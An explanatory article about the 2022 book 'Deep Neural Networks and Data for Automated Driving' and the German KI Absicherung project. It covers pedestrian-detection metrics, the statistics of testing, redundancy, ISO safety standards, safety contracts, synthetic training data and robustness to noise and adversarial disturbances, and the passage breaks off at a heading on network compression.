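# "Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving", the 2022 open-access book from the KI Absicherung project

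## The book, the project behind it and its survey of methods

*Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (2022) is an open-access book about machine perception in vehicles. It covers how software turns camera images into a description of the road, and how to show that it does so safely enough. The software is a deep neural network, a many-layered model whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than rules a programmer wrote. Tim Fingscheidt of TU Braunschweig, Hanno Gottschalk of the University of Wuppertal and Sebastian Houben of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS edited the book, and Springer published it.

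The book grew out of a literature survey that Houben was preparing with partners from KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI"), a large German research project. Fingscheidt saw a first draft, thought it too good to remain a project deliverable, and proposed building a book around it. The survey became Part I. Part II has 14 research chapters, which the editors group under data, robustness, uncertainty and interpretability, and safety and validation. The German economics ministry, which funded the project, also paid for open access.

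### KI Absicherung

The project ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022. Volkswagen led it, with Fraunhofer IAIS as deputy and scientific coordinator. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, it had a budget of €41 million, of which the ministry supplied €19.2 million. The institute lists 24 partners: four carmakers, five suppliers, seven technology firms and eight research institutions. Some accounts give 28, which matches the list if three external technology firms and the company that managed the project are added. Neither count includes TU Braunschweig, Fingscheidt's own university, or the research institute fortiss, though both did project work. They were probably among the "various subcontracted partners" that Bär, the head of the book's editorial office, mentions in a personal account, *KI Absicherung*.

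The partners needed one concrete task to argue about and chose pedestrian detection. fortiss' *KI Absicherung* explains that the project was needed because carmakers' existing processes for showing that a vehicle's functions are safe do not carry over easily to machine learning, and because in a highly automated car no driver takes over in an emergency.

Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance* describes how the project divided its work. Subproject one developed algorithms that detect pedestrians. Subproject two generated synthetic images of pedestrians in many situations, including rare ones, for training and testing. Subproject three built a toolkit of methods for examining and improving the networks. Subproject four tried to build an argument from the results about whether, and under what conditions, the detection function meets its safety requirements. Subproject five managed the project and talked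 to standards bodies and certifiers.

The book overlaps mainly with subproject three, whose task was to find and reduce insufficiencies. An insufficiency is a weakness of the learned model itself, such as brittleness or overconfidence, rather than a broken sensor or a coding error. Most chapters therefore supply material for a safety argument, and only one, by Simon Burton and colleagues, is about building one. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) starts from the same idea, that analyzing AI-specific insufficiencies can provide evidence for an assurance case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's remaining risk is acceptable).

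Fingscheidt and colleagues say in their preface that several chapters come from outside the project, but they don't name them. The chapters' acknowledgements partly indicate which ones. Acknowledgements of the project appear in the survey and in the chapters by Gottschalk and colleagues (on redundant perception systems), Stage and colleagues (on comparing datasets) and Hagn and Grau (on synthetic images). Bär also lists the chapter by Varghese and colleagues on compressing networks as project work. Three chapters don't credit the project: Klingner and Fingscheidt on training a network for two tasks at once, Hashemi and colleagues on adversarial attacks, and Rombach and colleagues on interpreting what a network has learned. A missing acknowledgement is weak evidence, but Bär co-wrote the Hashemi chapter and leaves it off the list of project publications, which is a second hint that it came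 from outside.

### What a perception network does

A camera image of a city street might show cars parked along the right-hand side and a woman stepping off the kerb between two of them.

The network receives the image as a grid of numbers. Each layer uses weights to combine the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer gives the answer. Training shows the network many images that people have labelled and adjusts the weights, often millions of them, so that its answers move closer to the labels. No one writes down what a pedestrian looks like or can read a definition from the weights afterwards.

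In object detection, the network draws a box around the woman and labels it "person", with a confidence between 0 and 1. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a class to every pixel, so the woman's pixels are labelled "human", the asphalt "road" and the vehicles "car".

Engineers judge a box by comparing it with one that a human annotator drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around the woman is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the network's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes overlap by 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. This counts as detecting her if the chosen threshold is 0.5, but at 0.7 the same box produces two errors, a missed detection (no acceptable box around a real person) and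 a false detection (a box that matches nobody). A reported miss rate therefore means little without its threshold. The two errors also have different consequences on the road, since a miss can kill someone and a false detection may make the car brake unnecessarily.

For segmentation the same idea works on pixels. For each class,

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the pixels that the network correctly gave to the class, FP those it wrongly gave to it, and FN those it should have given to it but did not. The average over all classes is the mean IoU, or mIoU, the figure that several of the book's chapters report. It weighs pixels and not people: a pedestrian far down the street covers so few pixels that a network can overlook her completely and lose almost nothing.

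Many of those figures come from Cityscapes, a public collection of 5,000 street images in which every pixel is labelled with a class. It is divided into 2,975 images for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. Good results on the validation images show only that a network copes with images from the same collection. If the woman steps off the kerb in heavy rain, or the manufacturer mounts a different camera, the images come from a different distribution than the training data, which is called domain shift. A domain is a space of possible inputs X together with a probability distribution P(x) over it, and domain shift is a change in that distribution between training and use. Its effect can be large even between ordinary collections of driving images. Klingner and Fingscheidt trained a standard segmentation network on Cityscapes and measured an mIoU of 63.5% on Cityscapes images,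 but 43.0% on images from another collection, KITTI.

### The survey: from weakness to remedy

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) surveys the methods that might help. Its 41 authors came from 16 institutions, including most of the project's carmakers and suppliers. They posted a preprint in April 2021, and the version in the book adds pointers to the chapters of Part II. The survey reflects the literature as of 2021, so methods it describes as untested were untested at that time.

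The survey defines a "safety mechanism" as any feasible method that addresses one or more safety concerns, and a "safety metric" as a measure of how well a mechanism does so. Most mechanisms target a single insufficiency, so a safety argument for a complex system will usually need several. The survey sorts the mechanisms into nine areas.

The first is the dataset. Networks do badly on inputs that differ in structure from their training data, so one group of methods is meant to widen that data. Augmentation flips, crops or recolours existing images, while in active learning people label the images about which the network is least certain. Another group is meant to detect inputs that are out of distribution, that is, unlike anything in the training data. In one such technique, a model is trained to reconstruct normal images, and a new image is flagged if the model reconstructs it poorly. By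 2021 researchers had developed this mostly for networks that give a whole image one label. Houben and colleagues leave open whether it works as well for detection and segmentation, both of which a car needs.

Robust training, the second area, deals with small changes in the input. The survey separates corruption robustness, which concerns natural disturbances such as noise or changing weather, from adversarial robustness, which concerns changes designed to cause an error. Stability training, an early method against corruptions, adds a penalty when the network's output for a clean image differs from its output for an altered copy. Houben and colleagues criticise this area more than any other. Researchers had tested most of these methods on small image-classification datasets, such as CIFAR-10, and very few rigorously on detection or segmentation. They had tried the adversarial methods against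 only a few types of attack, and the standard corruptions in the benchmarks may not be the ones a car meets. The survey warns that without better evaluation engineers risk becoming overconfident in their networks, which would itself harm safety. For someone assembling a safety case, this matters more than any single method, because a robustness score from CIFAR-10 is hardly evidence that a network will detect a pedestrian at the kerb.

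The survey treats adversarial attacks as a separate area. The attacker may know the network's weights (a white-box attack) or see only its outputs (a black-box attack). Some attacks change pixels invisibly, while others still work when printed. Eykholt and colleagues misled a road sign classifier with black and white stickers, and Lee and Kolter made a patch that suppresses every detection in an image without touching any of the objects. In the street scene, a poster on a wall could in principle keep the network from detecting the woman. The best defence known in 2021 was adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data and slows training considerably. Many other defences try to clean the image first, and they often work only because they hide the gradients (the directions in which a change of pixels most affects the output) from the attacker. Athalye and colleagues had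 shown that hiding the gradients does not reliably protect a network.

Interpretability methods aim to show engineers why a network fails. Attribution methods highlight the pixels that mattered most for an answer, for instance by blanking out parts of the image and checking when the answer changes. Surrogate models imitate the network with something readable, such as a set of if-then rules. Both are hard to evaluate because there is no agreed definition of a good explanation and no correct one to compare with. When an attribution map highlights the parked car instead of the woman, an engineer may be unable to tell whether the network relied on the wrong part of the image or the map is wrong.

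The fifth and sixth areas, uncertainty and aggregation, both concern how far to trust a single output. Networks tend to assign too much confidence to their outputs, especially on unfamiliar data. Work on uncertainty includes calibration, which adjusts confidence scores to match how often the network is right, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures the spread of the outputs. Aggregation combines information from several networks (an ensemble), several sensors, or successive video frames, where a pedestrian visible in one frame should not vanish in the next. The computation needed for a plain ensemble grows in proportion to the number of networks.

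The survey's seventh topic is verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements are enough for safety. The survey covers several systematic ways to test networks, including differential testing, which trains several networks for the same task and looks for images on which they disagree. This method misses any weakness that all the networks share. A more fundamental problem is that machine learning is usually used for tasks that nobody can specify formally. One can prove that a program sorts a list because "sorted" has a formal definition, but "contains a pedestrian" has no definition in terms of pixels, so there is little one can prove about whether a network detects pedestrians correctly.

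The last two areas, architecture and compression, matter because a vehicle must make decisions in near real time on limited hardware. A network that performs several tasks can save computation by sharing its early layers among them. Pruning removes weights or whole filters that contribute little, and quantization stores the remaining numbers less precisely. Deep compression, which combines the two, shrank AlexNet, an early and oversized network, by a factor of 35 without loss of accuracy. On the already compact SqueezeNet, the factor was about 10. A safety engineer wants to preserve robustness as well as accuracy on clean images, but Houben and colleagues cite work by Ye and colleagues in which naive compression made networks easier to attack. Attempts to preserve robustness while compressing had again mostly been limited to image classification and small datasets.

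After some fifty pages of methods, the survey concludes that these methods will not by themselves yield safe systems, "and neither will their future extensions", because there are limits to how far anyone can quantify complex real-world contexts. It gives this reason in a sentence without arguing it at length, and a literature review cannot establish such a claim about all future methods. The material it covers does lend the claim some support. A robustness score depends on which corruptions someone chose, just as a test suite depends on which situations someone listed, and improving the network does not show that the choice was right. The survey also calls for practical experience. It says engineers should use the methods to gather evidence, build a tight safety argument from it, and then test whether that argument holds in varied situations.

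## How to show that a perception network is safe enough

One way to show that a vehicle is safe enough is to test it for so long that luck cannot explain a good record. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic calculate how long that would take. They take their safety standard from the German transport ministry's ethics committee, which in 2017 accepted automated driving only if it promises to do less harm than human drivers.

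### Testing by distance

Germany had 3,046 road deaths in 2019, or 4.0 per billion km, which is about one every 250 million km. In the book's best case, an automated vehicle must be ten times safer than human drivers, and perception may account for half of the remaining risk, because other parts of the vehicle can also cause deaths. Perception may then cause at most one death per 5 billion km, one-twentieth of the 2019 rate.

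Let p be this tolerable probability of a death per kilometre. If the true probability were p, the chance of driving N kilometres without a death would be (1 − p)^N, or very nearly e^(−pN). To claim with 95% confidence that the system is better than p, a tester needs this chance to be no more than α = 0.05. That gives

N ≥ −ln(α) / p ≈ 3 × 5 billion km = 15 billion km,

provided nobody dies during the test. A single death would raise the requirement to about 24 billion km.

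Testing perception also requires labelled images. With one frame every 10 m, 15 billion km of driving yields 1.5 trillion frames. Drawing the bounding boxes in one frame takes about five minutes, which costs about €0.77 at the 2019 minimum wage. Labelling every frame would therefore cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year.

Gottschalk and colleagues call several of these inputs ad hoc, including the tenfold improvement, perception's half share of the risk and the 10 m between frames. Their worst case uses harsher values throughout and requires 23,000 trillion frames. The chapter's text gives the cost of labelling them as €51,800 trillion, but its table gives ten times as much, which is arithmetically correct. The best and worst cases differ by more than five orders of magnitude, so the calculation is no use as a budget, but even the best case is unaffordable. Kalra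 and Paddock reached a similar conclusion in 2016.

The authors do not skip frames in which nothing happens, because cars on autopilot have had fatal crashes in situations that a human would have considered harmless. Missed pedestrians are far more common than deaths, so an engineer might count them instead. But converting a miss rate into a death rate requires separate evidence of how often a miss leads to a death.

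### Redundancy and correlated errors

Suppose two networks detect pedestrians separately, and the car brakes if either finds one. The car then misses a pedestrian only if both networks do. If the networks fail independently, each with probability p_sub, both fail with probability p_sub². For the pair to fail once in 5 billion km, each network can fail once in about 71,000 km. Testing both takes 52 million frames, which would cost about €40 million at €0.77 per frame, roughly the budget of KI Absicherung. Three independent networks would need only 1.5 million frames.

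The catch is independence. Let ρ be the correlation between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. The pair then fails with a probability of about

ρ · p_sub + p_sub².

Because p_sub is tiny, its square is so small that even a slight correlation ρ between the networks' errors outweighs it. At ρ = 0.01, which is very weak by most standards, each network must fail no more than once in 50 million km. The test then needs 36.9 billion frames, about 700 times as many as if the errors were independent.

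Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlate between pairs of small image classifiers, using EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, which holds small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained pairs of networks with the same or different training data, architecture and method of setting initial weights, running each of the eight combinations ten times. On EMNIST, the errors correlated at 0.71 whenever the two networks had learned from the same data, whatever else differed. Separate training data lowered this to about 0.58. On CIFAR10, separate data lowered the correlation from about 0.74 to 0.65 and average accuracy from 72% to 66%.

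The correlation also varied with how unsure the networks were. It was close to 1 among the images on which both were surest, and between 0.23 and 0.45 among those on which they were least certain. Confident errors are presumably few, so the high values may rest on a small number of images. Still, a check on the network's reported confidence would miss these errors.

Next they tried to reduce the correlation between the two networks' errors by penalising each network during training for giving probability to the other's wrong answers. A strong penalty on EMNIST pushed the correlation below 0.3 but cut average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. A mild one brought the correlation to around 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, a useful gain that does little for the testing problem. In an experiment with five ordinarily trained networks, all five failed together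 on about 4 in 100 images, whereas independent errors would have coincided on only a few images per million.

Giving the networks different views worked better. In a test on 3D-MNIST, a set of three-dimensional digits, five networks each saw the digit from a different angle. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.24 without any penalty, and combining the networks raised accuracy from 70% for one to 89% for all five. Even so, the lowest correlation observed would reduce the test data needed by an estimated factor of ten at most.

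These are toy tasks, and a rotated digit does not represent a second sensor well. Darkness hampers a camera but not a lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light, so their errors might correlate much less. The chapter does not test this, and it states that its results do not carry over directly to such sensors.

A manufacturer that hopes for a low correlation must still prove it, and here the original problem returns. To get the full saving, ρ must be no larger than about p_sub, which is √p. An estimate of a correlation near zero from N observations has a standard error of about 1/√N. Squeezing that error below √p therefore takes

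N ≈ z² / p

observations, where z² depends on the desired confidence and lies between about 3 and 14 in the chapter. The direct test also required a small number divided by p, so nothing has been gained. What matters is how often both networks fail at once, and counting such rare double failures takes about as long as counting the system's failures directly. An argument from redundancy thus has to rest partly on reasons why two sensors should fail differently, because test data alone cannot carry it.

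### The record of driverless fleets

Since the book appeared, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, converts this to about 437 million km, which is roughly 3% of the best-case figure of 15 billion km. Even showing that it matches the German death rate of 2019 would take 750 million km without a death. Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities.

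Gottschalk and colleagues note that measuring injuries instead of deaths reduces the data requirement about a hundredfold, which makes the fleet's record informative. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, about 3 instead of 58. It also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer injury crashes of all kinds. The improvement for serious injuries is greater than the tenfold improvement in the book's best case, while the improvement for injuries of any severity is between five- and sixfold.

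An outside study based on fewer miles supports the direction of these results. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. The institute could calculate these reductions only for Waymo because other companies do not publish their mileage.

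Driverless cars have been involved in fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area described a multi-car wreck in San Francisco as the first. In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car struck him and threw him into a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The book's formula concerns deaths that perception causes, so applying it to a fleet means deciding who or what caused each crash. Those decisions can change the result considerably. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

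The bigger difficulty for a safety case is that this evidence comes after the cars are on the road. It also covers whole vehicles, with several kinds of sensor and occasional remote help, driving on city streets without much snow, and it combines results from many software versions. Waymo completes a separate safety case before releasing a system, then uses this evidence to check it. Gottschalk and colleagues likewise warn against putting vehicles on the road first and judging the risk from the fleet's experience.

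### What the standards ask for

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions*, Burton, Hellert and colleagues concede that measuring the failure probability directly works only for trivial examples, so they ask how several weaker, indirect kinds of evidence can support one another. They frame the problem using three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

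ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, meaning hardware faults and design errors. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it and how well someone can control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and higher levels call for more rigorous development methods. For software, the standard prescribes methods and desirable properties, not failure rates. The standard fits neural networks poorly because a network can run exactly as programmed and still miss a pedestrian.

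ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers that gap. It addresses risk from a function that is not good enough for its task or that people foreseeably misuse. Developers must find as many unsafe situations as they can, make them safe, and reduce the number of unsafe situations they don't know about. They must also set a numerical acceptance criterion for each hazard, but the standard doesn't specify the numbers. ISO/TR 4804, a set of guidelines for automated driving, calls for a vehicle that is demonstrably safer than an average human driver and poses no unreasonable risk. It recommends combining qualitative and quantitative arguments.

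None of the three gave much guidance on machine learning when the chapter appeared, and ISO 21448 was still a draft. ISO published the final version in 2022. In December 2024 it published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a specification for AI in production road vehicles. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as a complement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It covers safety requirements, data, architecture, testing and the evidence for an assurance argument. It concentrates on machine learning but, according to its scope, does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

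The rules are still changing. ISO has listed ISO PAS 8800 as due for revision since February 2026, and in March it dropped a proposed second part on general requirements, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. A technical report with worked automotive examples would probably help engineers more, but work on it began only in June 2026, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Thomas and Conrad conclude that no industry yet has a universally accepted set of rules for safety-critical machine learning, so following a standard cannot by itself show that a network is safe enough.

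### A contract for a pedestrian detector

"Detect pedestrians on the road" is too vague to test. Burton and colleagues call the distance between what society expects and what an engineer can specify the semantic gap, and they try to narrow it with a safety contract. The contract states what the network may assume about its surroundings and what it must then guarantee. Their example is for city traffic:

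| Part of the contract | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Assumptions | Pedestrians measure 50 to 250 cm and are 3 to 50 m away |
| Guaranteed detection | The network detects every pedestrian of whom other objects hide less than half |
| Guaranteed accuracy | In each frame, the box is within 20 cm of the true one |
| Guaranteed confidence | At least 70% for each successful classification |

While parked cars hide more than half of the woman stepping out between them, the contract does not require the network to detect her. Some other part of the system must deal with the danger, for instance by slowing the vehicle down beside parked cars. This makes it clear to everyone where the network's responsibility ends.

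The contract must also specify how often the network may break it. The chapter suggests a "remaining accuracy rate" of 95%, meaning the network is both correct and confident on 95% of inputs, with the remaining errors spread evenly over all scenarios. This allows one failure in 20 inputs, far more than one in billions of kilometres, so a later component must make up the difference by checking detections over time and against radar and lidar. Its ability to do so depends on how often it fails on the same pedestrian as the network, which is the correlation problem again. The chapter says engineers need a detailed understanding of both components to set the number, but it does not work through a calculation.

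### Four kinds of evidence

To decide what evidence to collect, Burton and colleagues trace how a failure comes about. Gaps in the training data, for example, leave an insufficiency in the network, and in some situation this makes the network break its contract. Engineers can measure the failures, look for the insufficiency, prevent it during development or limit its effects on the road. This gives four categories:

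- Residual failure rates, such as the share of pedestrians the network misses on a test set. The test report must justify its IoU threshold and explain which misses matter for safety.
- Tests for particular insufficiencies. To check for brittleness, engineers can add artificial rain, noise or blur to images and see whether the network still performs as required.
- Design-time controls, which are measures taken during development, such as analysing the network's errors for patterns and correcting what causes them.
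- Operation-time controls, which work while the car is driving. A rain sensor can show that the car has left its operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to work), and other monitors flag unfamiliar images or uncertain outputs.

Failure rates from a limited test set do not reliably generalize to the full range of situations the contract covers, so the authors also want the other three categories. A team that finds its network brittle should also trust its measured miss rate less.

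Producing this evidence takes people who seldom work together. The chapter proposes "evidence workstreams" with four roles. A method developer builds a measure against a specific insufficiency, a data engineer supplies data and checks its coverage, a test engineer designs a test of the measure, and a safety engineer judges whether the result is valid evidence. If the measure works, it goes into the system and the test results go into the assurance case. If not, the team combines it with other measures or picks a new one. The method developer runs the tests but the test engineer specifies them, which offers some protection against developers judging their own work.

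A visual analysis tool from Fraunhofer IAIS is the chapter's most concrete example of a design-time control. It lists every pedestrian in the test images, with properties such as size and position and how well the network detected them. An analyst plotted the pedestrians' height in pixels against IoU. Taller pedestrians generally scored better, but some tall ones scored badly. The analyst selected those points, opened the images and found that many of the people listed as pedestrians were riding bicycles.

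An average score would have hidden this. The finding remains a hypothesis because the chapter does not report a follow-up test. The network may be bad at recognising cyclists, or the labels may count them as pedestrians when the training did not. The example contract doesn't say whether a person on a bicycle is a pedestrian, so the contract may need to change as well as the network.

### Joining the pieces into an argument

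Burton and colleagues arrange the evidence in goal structuring notation, which draws an argument as a tree. A safety goal is at the top. Strategies below it describe how the goal breaks down into smaller claims, and the evidence for each claim is at the bottom. Side notes record assumptions, context and justifications.

For the pedestrian detector, the top goal might be that the car does not hit people because its perception missed them. A claim below it would be that the network fulfils its contract often enough. One branch could then contain the argument that the network works in rain, supported by tests on rainy images and the rain sensor that detects when conditions exceed the design limits. Another could cover cyclists, but that branch has no evidence at its end until someone tests the hypothesis from the plot. The tree shows where evidence is missing, but not how strongly the evidence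 supports the top goal, and a tidy diagram can rest on weak tests. The authors list how to combine and weigh quantitative and qualitative evidence as a question for future research.

They conclude that engineers can build a convincing case this way if the system's design openly allows for the network's insufficiencies and they can determine the remaining failures "with sufficient confidence". Judging what is sufficient requires a definition of acceptable residual risk, which they leave to society and the law. Gottschalk and colleagues found that German legislation of the time dealt with the vehicle's sensing equipment but set no minimum performance for the AI that interprets its data.

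The condition about remaining failures is harder to meet because it brings back the statistical problem that the indirect route was supposed to avoid. The four categories give reasons to believe that a test result holds beyond the situations tested, but the chapter has no method for calculating how far. Gottschalk and colleagues see some hope in synthetic test images and in comparing a network with a stronger one on unlabelled recordings. The comparison, however, has the same blind spot as differential testing.

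A successor to KI Absicherung is now working on this gap. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes the project of the same name, which has 24 partners and a budget of €34.5 million and runs from March 2025 to February 2028. The project again uses pedestrian detection, in three use cases of increasing complexity, and links its methods to ISO 26262, SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800. Fraunhofer IKS is writing the safety requirements as contracts and developing a way to quantify how far a system fulfils them and how much confidence the argument deserves. The partners include TÜV AI.Lab and Germany's federal highway research institute, so people from testing and road safety research are involved while the method is being developed.

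## Preparing data and training networks to withstand disturbances

Camera cars rarely record someone stepping out from between parked vehicles in heavy rain, and nobody can safely stage the scene with real people. Software can render it as often as needed. Because the software places every object, it can also output the correct label for every pixel, which saves the cost of labelling by hand. But a network trained on rendered images usually does much worse on real ones.

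### Adding a camera's flaws to rendered images

Rendered images differ from real ones partly because rendering software simulates an ideal camera, while real cameras add noise, blur and coloured fringes. In *Optimized Data Synthesis for DNN Training and Validation by Sensor Artifact Simulation*, Hagn and Grau of Intel add these flaws to 21,802 rendered training images from KI Absicherung. Their program blurs each image, shifts its red and blue channels slightly apart towards the edges and adds random noise. It then sets the exposure so that the brightest 2% of pixels saturate, and applies a brightness curve like a real sensor's. Hagn and Grau took the initial settings from Cityscapes photographs, for example by measuring how much the colour varies across an evenly coloured surface.

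To improve the settings, they needed a number for how far the rendered images still were from the real ones. They obtained it in three steps:

1. Train one copy of the segmentation network DeepLabV3+ on the rendered images and another on Cityscapes.
2. Run both on the Cityscapes validation images and calculate the mIoU of each image separately.
3. Sort each network's scores from worst to best and compare them rank by rank.

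If p_i and q_i are the i-th lowest scores of the two networks and there are n images, the distance is

EMD = (1/n) · Σ |p_i − q_i|.

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is how far, on average, one network's scores would have to move to match the other's. It is 0 if the two sets of scores are identical when sorted, and it cannot exceed 100. Hagn and Grau also trained six networks on Cityscapes from different random starting weights. The six had almost the same distribution of scores, so the measure does not depend much on chance in training.

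The distance between two datasets can differ by direction. On BDD100K, a collection of real driving images, a network trained on the more varied Mapillary Vistas collection scores almost as well as one trained on BDD100K itself, and the distance is 1.4. In the other direction it is 10.4, because training on BDD100K prepares a network less well for Mapillary's variety. The usual measure, the Fréchet inception distance, is the same in both directions.

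A search procedure then repeatedly adjusted the camera settings, retrained the network briefly and measured the distance again. The results on Cityscapes, over 11 classes, were:

| Training images | mIoU | IoU for people | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rendered, no camera flaws | 40.4% | 51.3% | 32.7 |
| Rendered, flaws measured by hand | 44.7% | 59.2% | 29.8 |
| Rendered, flaws tuned by the search | 47.6% | 59.7% | 26.5 |
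| Cityscapes | 81.6% | 82.6% | – |

Imitating the camera gained seven points and left a gap of 34. For people, the settings measured by hand achieved nearly all of the gain. The search hardly changed these settings, raising the noise setting from 3 to 3.0000005 and the share of saturated pixels from 2.0% to 2.11%. Such small changes seem unlikely to add three points of mIoU, so some of that increase may be chance variation between training runs. Hagn and Grau also used the same validation images to tune the settings and to report the gain. They warn that a weakness found on rendered images counts only if someone can show that the difference between rendered and real images did not cause it.

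Their measure needs labels and a trained segmentation network for each dataset. In *Analysis and Comparison of Datasets by Leveraging Data Distributions in Latent Spaces*, Stage, Ries and colleagues use a method that needs neither. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They then measure how far new images lie from the training images in this compressed "latent" space. Only three of their 24 combinations of autoencoder and distance measure detected all five changes tested, which included snow, night and a move from Boston to Singapore.

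Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, review more than 40 methods for bridging the gap between rendered and real images and still call it a major obstacle for automated vehicles. They find that the field has moved to foundation models, which are large networks already trained on huge collections of web images. Engineers then use rendered street scenes mainly to adapt the model to segmentation, as in *Rein++* (2025) and *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026). Schwonberg and Gottschalk object that older methods which use real photographs during training avoid the problem instead of solving it. One could object to foundation models on similar grounds, though this may not matter to an engineer who only wants a better network.

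Training on synthetic data that closely matches one real dataset can make networks perform worse on others. *RealDriveSim* (2025) compares rendered datasets, including Synscapes, which was designed to resemble Cityscapes. Networks trained on Synscapes did best on Cityscapes, but their scores dropped sharply on BDD100K. Hagn and Grau's tuned images did not have this problem, since tuning reduced their distance to all five real datasets in the comparison.

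### Searching rendered scenes for failures

Rendering is also useful for testing, because an engineer can change one thing in a scene and see when the network fails. *A Variational Deep Synthesis Approach for Perception Validation* describes a system that Grau, Hagn and Syed Sha built for this. The system places objects on a street according to probabilistic rules, using a library of about 500 objects, including 180 models of people. It then varies details such as a person's position or the time of day, adds the camera flaws, runs the network and compares the output with the exact labels.

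One experiment varied how much of a pedestrian other objects hide. It used about 30,000 rendered images, each showing one person, whose position and orientation on the pavement and the road varied. The rendering program has the person's full outline, so it can calculate exactly what share is hidden. Two segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes became less accurate as more of the person was hidden, DeepLabV3+ from about 15% and Detectron2 from about 35%. Burton and colleagues' example contract requires detection until half the person is hidden, so both networks would start to lose accuracy while detection is still required. However, the experiment measured correctly labelled pixels, and a network can mislabel some of a person's pixels and still detect the person.

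The individual results scatter widely around these averages because sunlight, shadow and the direction the person faced also varied. Grau and colleagues conclude that a few factors cannot describe how well a perception function works. Engineers should therefore not treat 15% as a safe limit.

In a second experiment, Grau and colleagues looked at clothing. They used 2,640 images and counted only people who should have been easy to detect because they appeared large and were less than a quarter hidden. The detector still missed six of the models at least some of the time. It never found a doctor in white clothes, and it often missed a man and a woman in traditional dress that covered most of the body. Grau and colleagues suspect the training images included nobody dressed like this. They expect adding such people would help, but do not report trying it.

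They found another probable gap in the training data when a segmentation network labelled the road under a pedestrian as pavement. Nearly all the pedestrians in its training images had stood on the pavement. This kind of error matters when someone has just stepped off the kerb.

The system could build only flat, rectangular street layouts, and rendering one image took 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 30,000 images take at least 5,000 hours of computing. *VALERIE22* (2023) is a later dataset from the same framework, with the camera simulation built in.

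### Training with a second task

Once the data is ready, engineers can try to make the network itself less sensitive to disturbances. In *Improved DNN Robustness by Multi-task Training with an Auxiliary Self-Supervised Task*, Klingner and Fingscheidt do this without extra labels by training one network to segment an image and estimate the distance to whatever each pixel shows. The two tasks share the early layers and have separate final ones.

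The network learns the depth task from ordinary video. It estimates the depth of every pixel in a frame, while a helper network estimates how the camera moved between that frame and a neighbouring one. These estimates determine where each point should appear in the neighbouring frame, so the program can reconstruct the original frame from the neighbouring one. Training reduces the differences between the reconstruction and the actual frame, which indicate errors in the estimates.

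Training the network to estimate depth as well could help segmentation because the shared layers must capture the layout of the scene as well as the look of each class, and they learn from far more images than have been labelled. The car does not have to run the depth layers, so the method adds no computation while driving.

Klingner and Fingscheidt trained segmentation on the labelled Cityscapes images. For depth they used unlabelled video, either 83,300 frames from Cityscapes or 28,937 from KITTI. A weighting method called GradNorm kept the two tasks learning at a similar pace. They then disturbed the test images with random noise and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that moves every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. In the results below, the typical change was 8 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255, and the last two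 columns give the share of the clean score that remained:

| Training | mIoU on clean images | Remaining under noise | Remaining under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segmentation alone | 63.5% | 44.7% | 9.6% |
| With depth from Cityscapes video | 67.1% | 42.5% | 16.4% |
| With depth from KITTI video | 66.4% | 65.4% | 33.4% |

Depth training on Cityscapes video helped against weaker noise but not at this strength. Klingner and Fingscheidt infer that most of the improvement comes from the extra data from another source, and less from the second task. They do not compare depth estimation with other ways of using the KITTI images, so a different task might work just as well. The protection against attacks is also limited, since a third of 66.4% is an mIoU of about 22%, which is far too low for driving.

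FGSM calculates a new disturbance for each image. In *Improving Transferability of Generated Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Image Classification and Segmentation*, Hashemi, Bär and colleagues show that one fixed pattern can fool a network on most images, and can also fool networks other than the one used to create it. They propose including such patterns in robustness tests, which testers could then run without access to the network's weights.

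### Compressing a network without losing robustness

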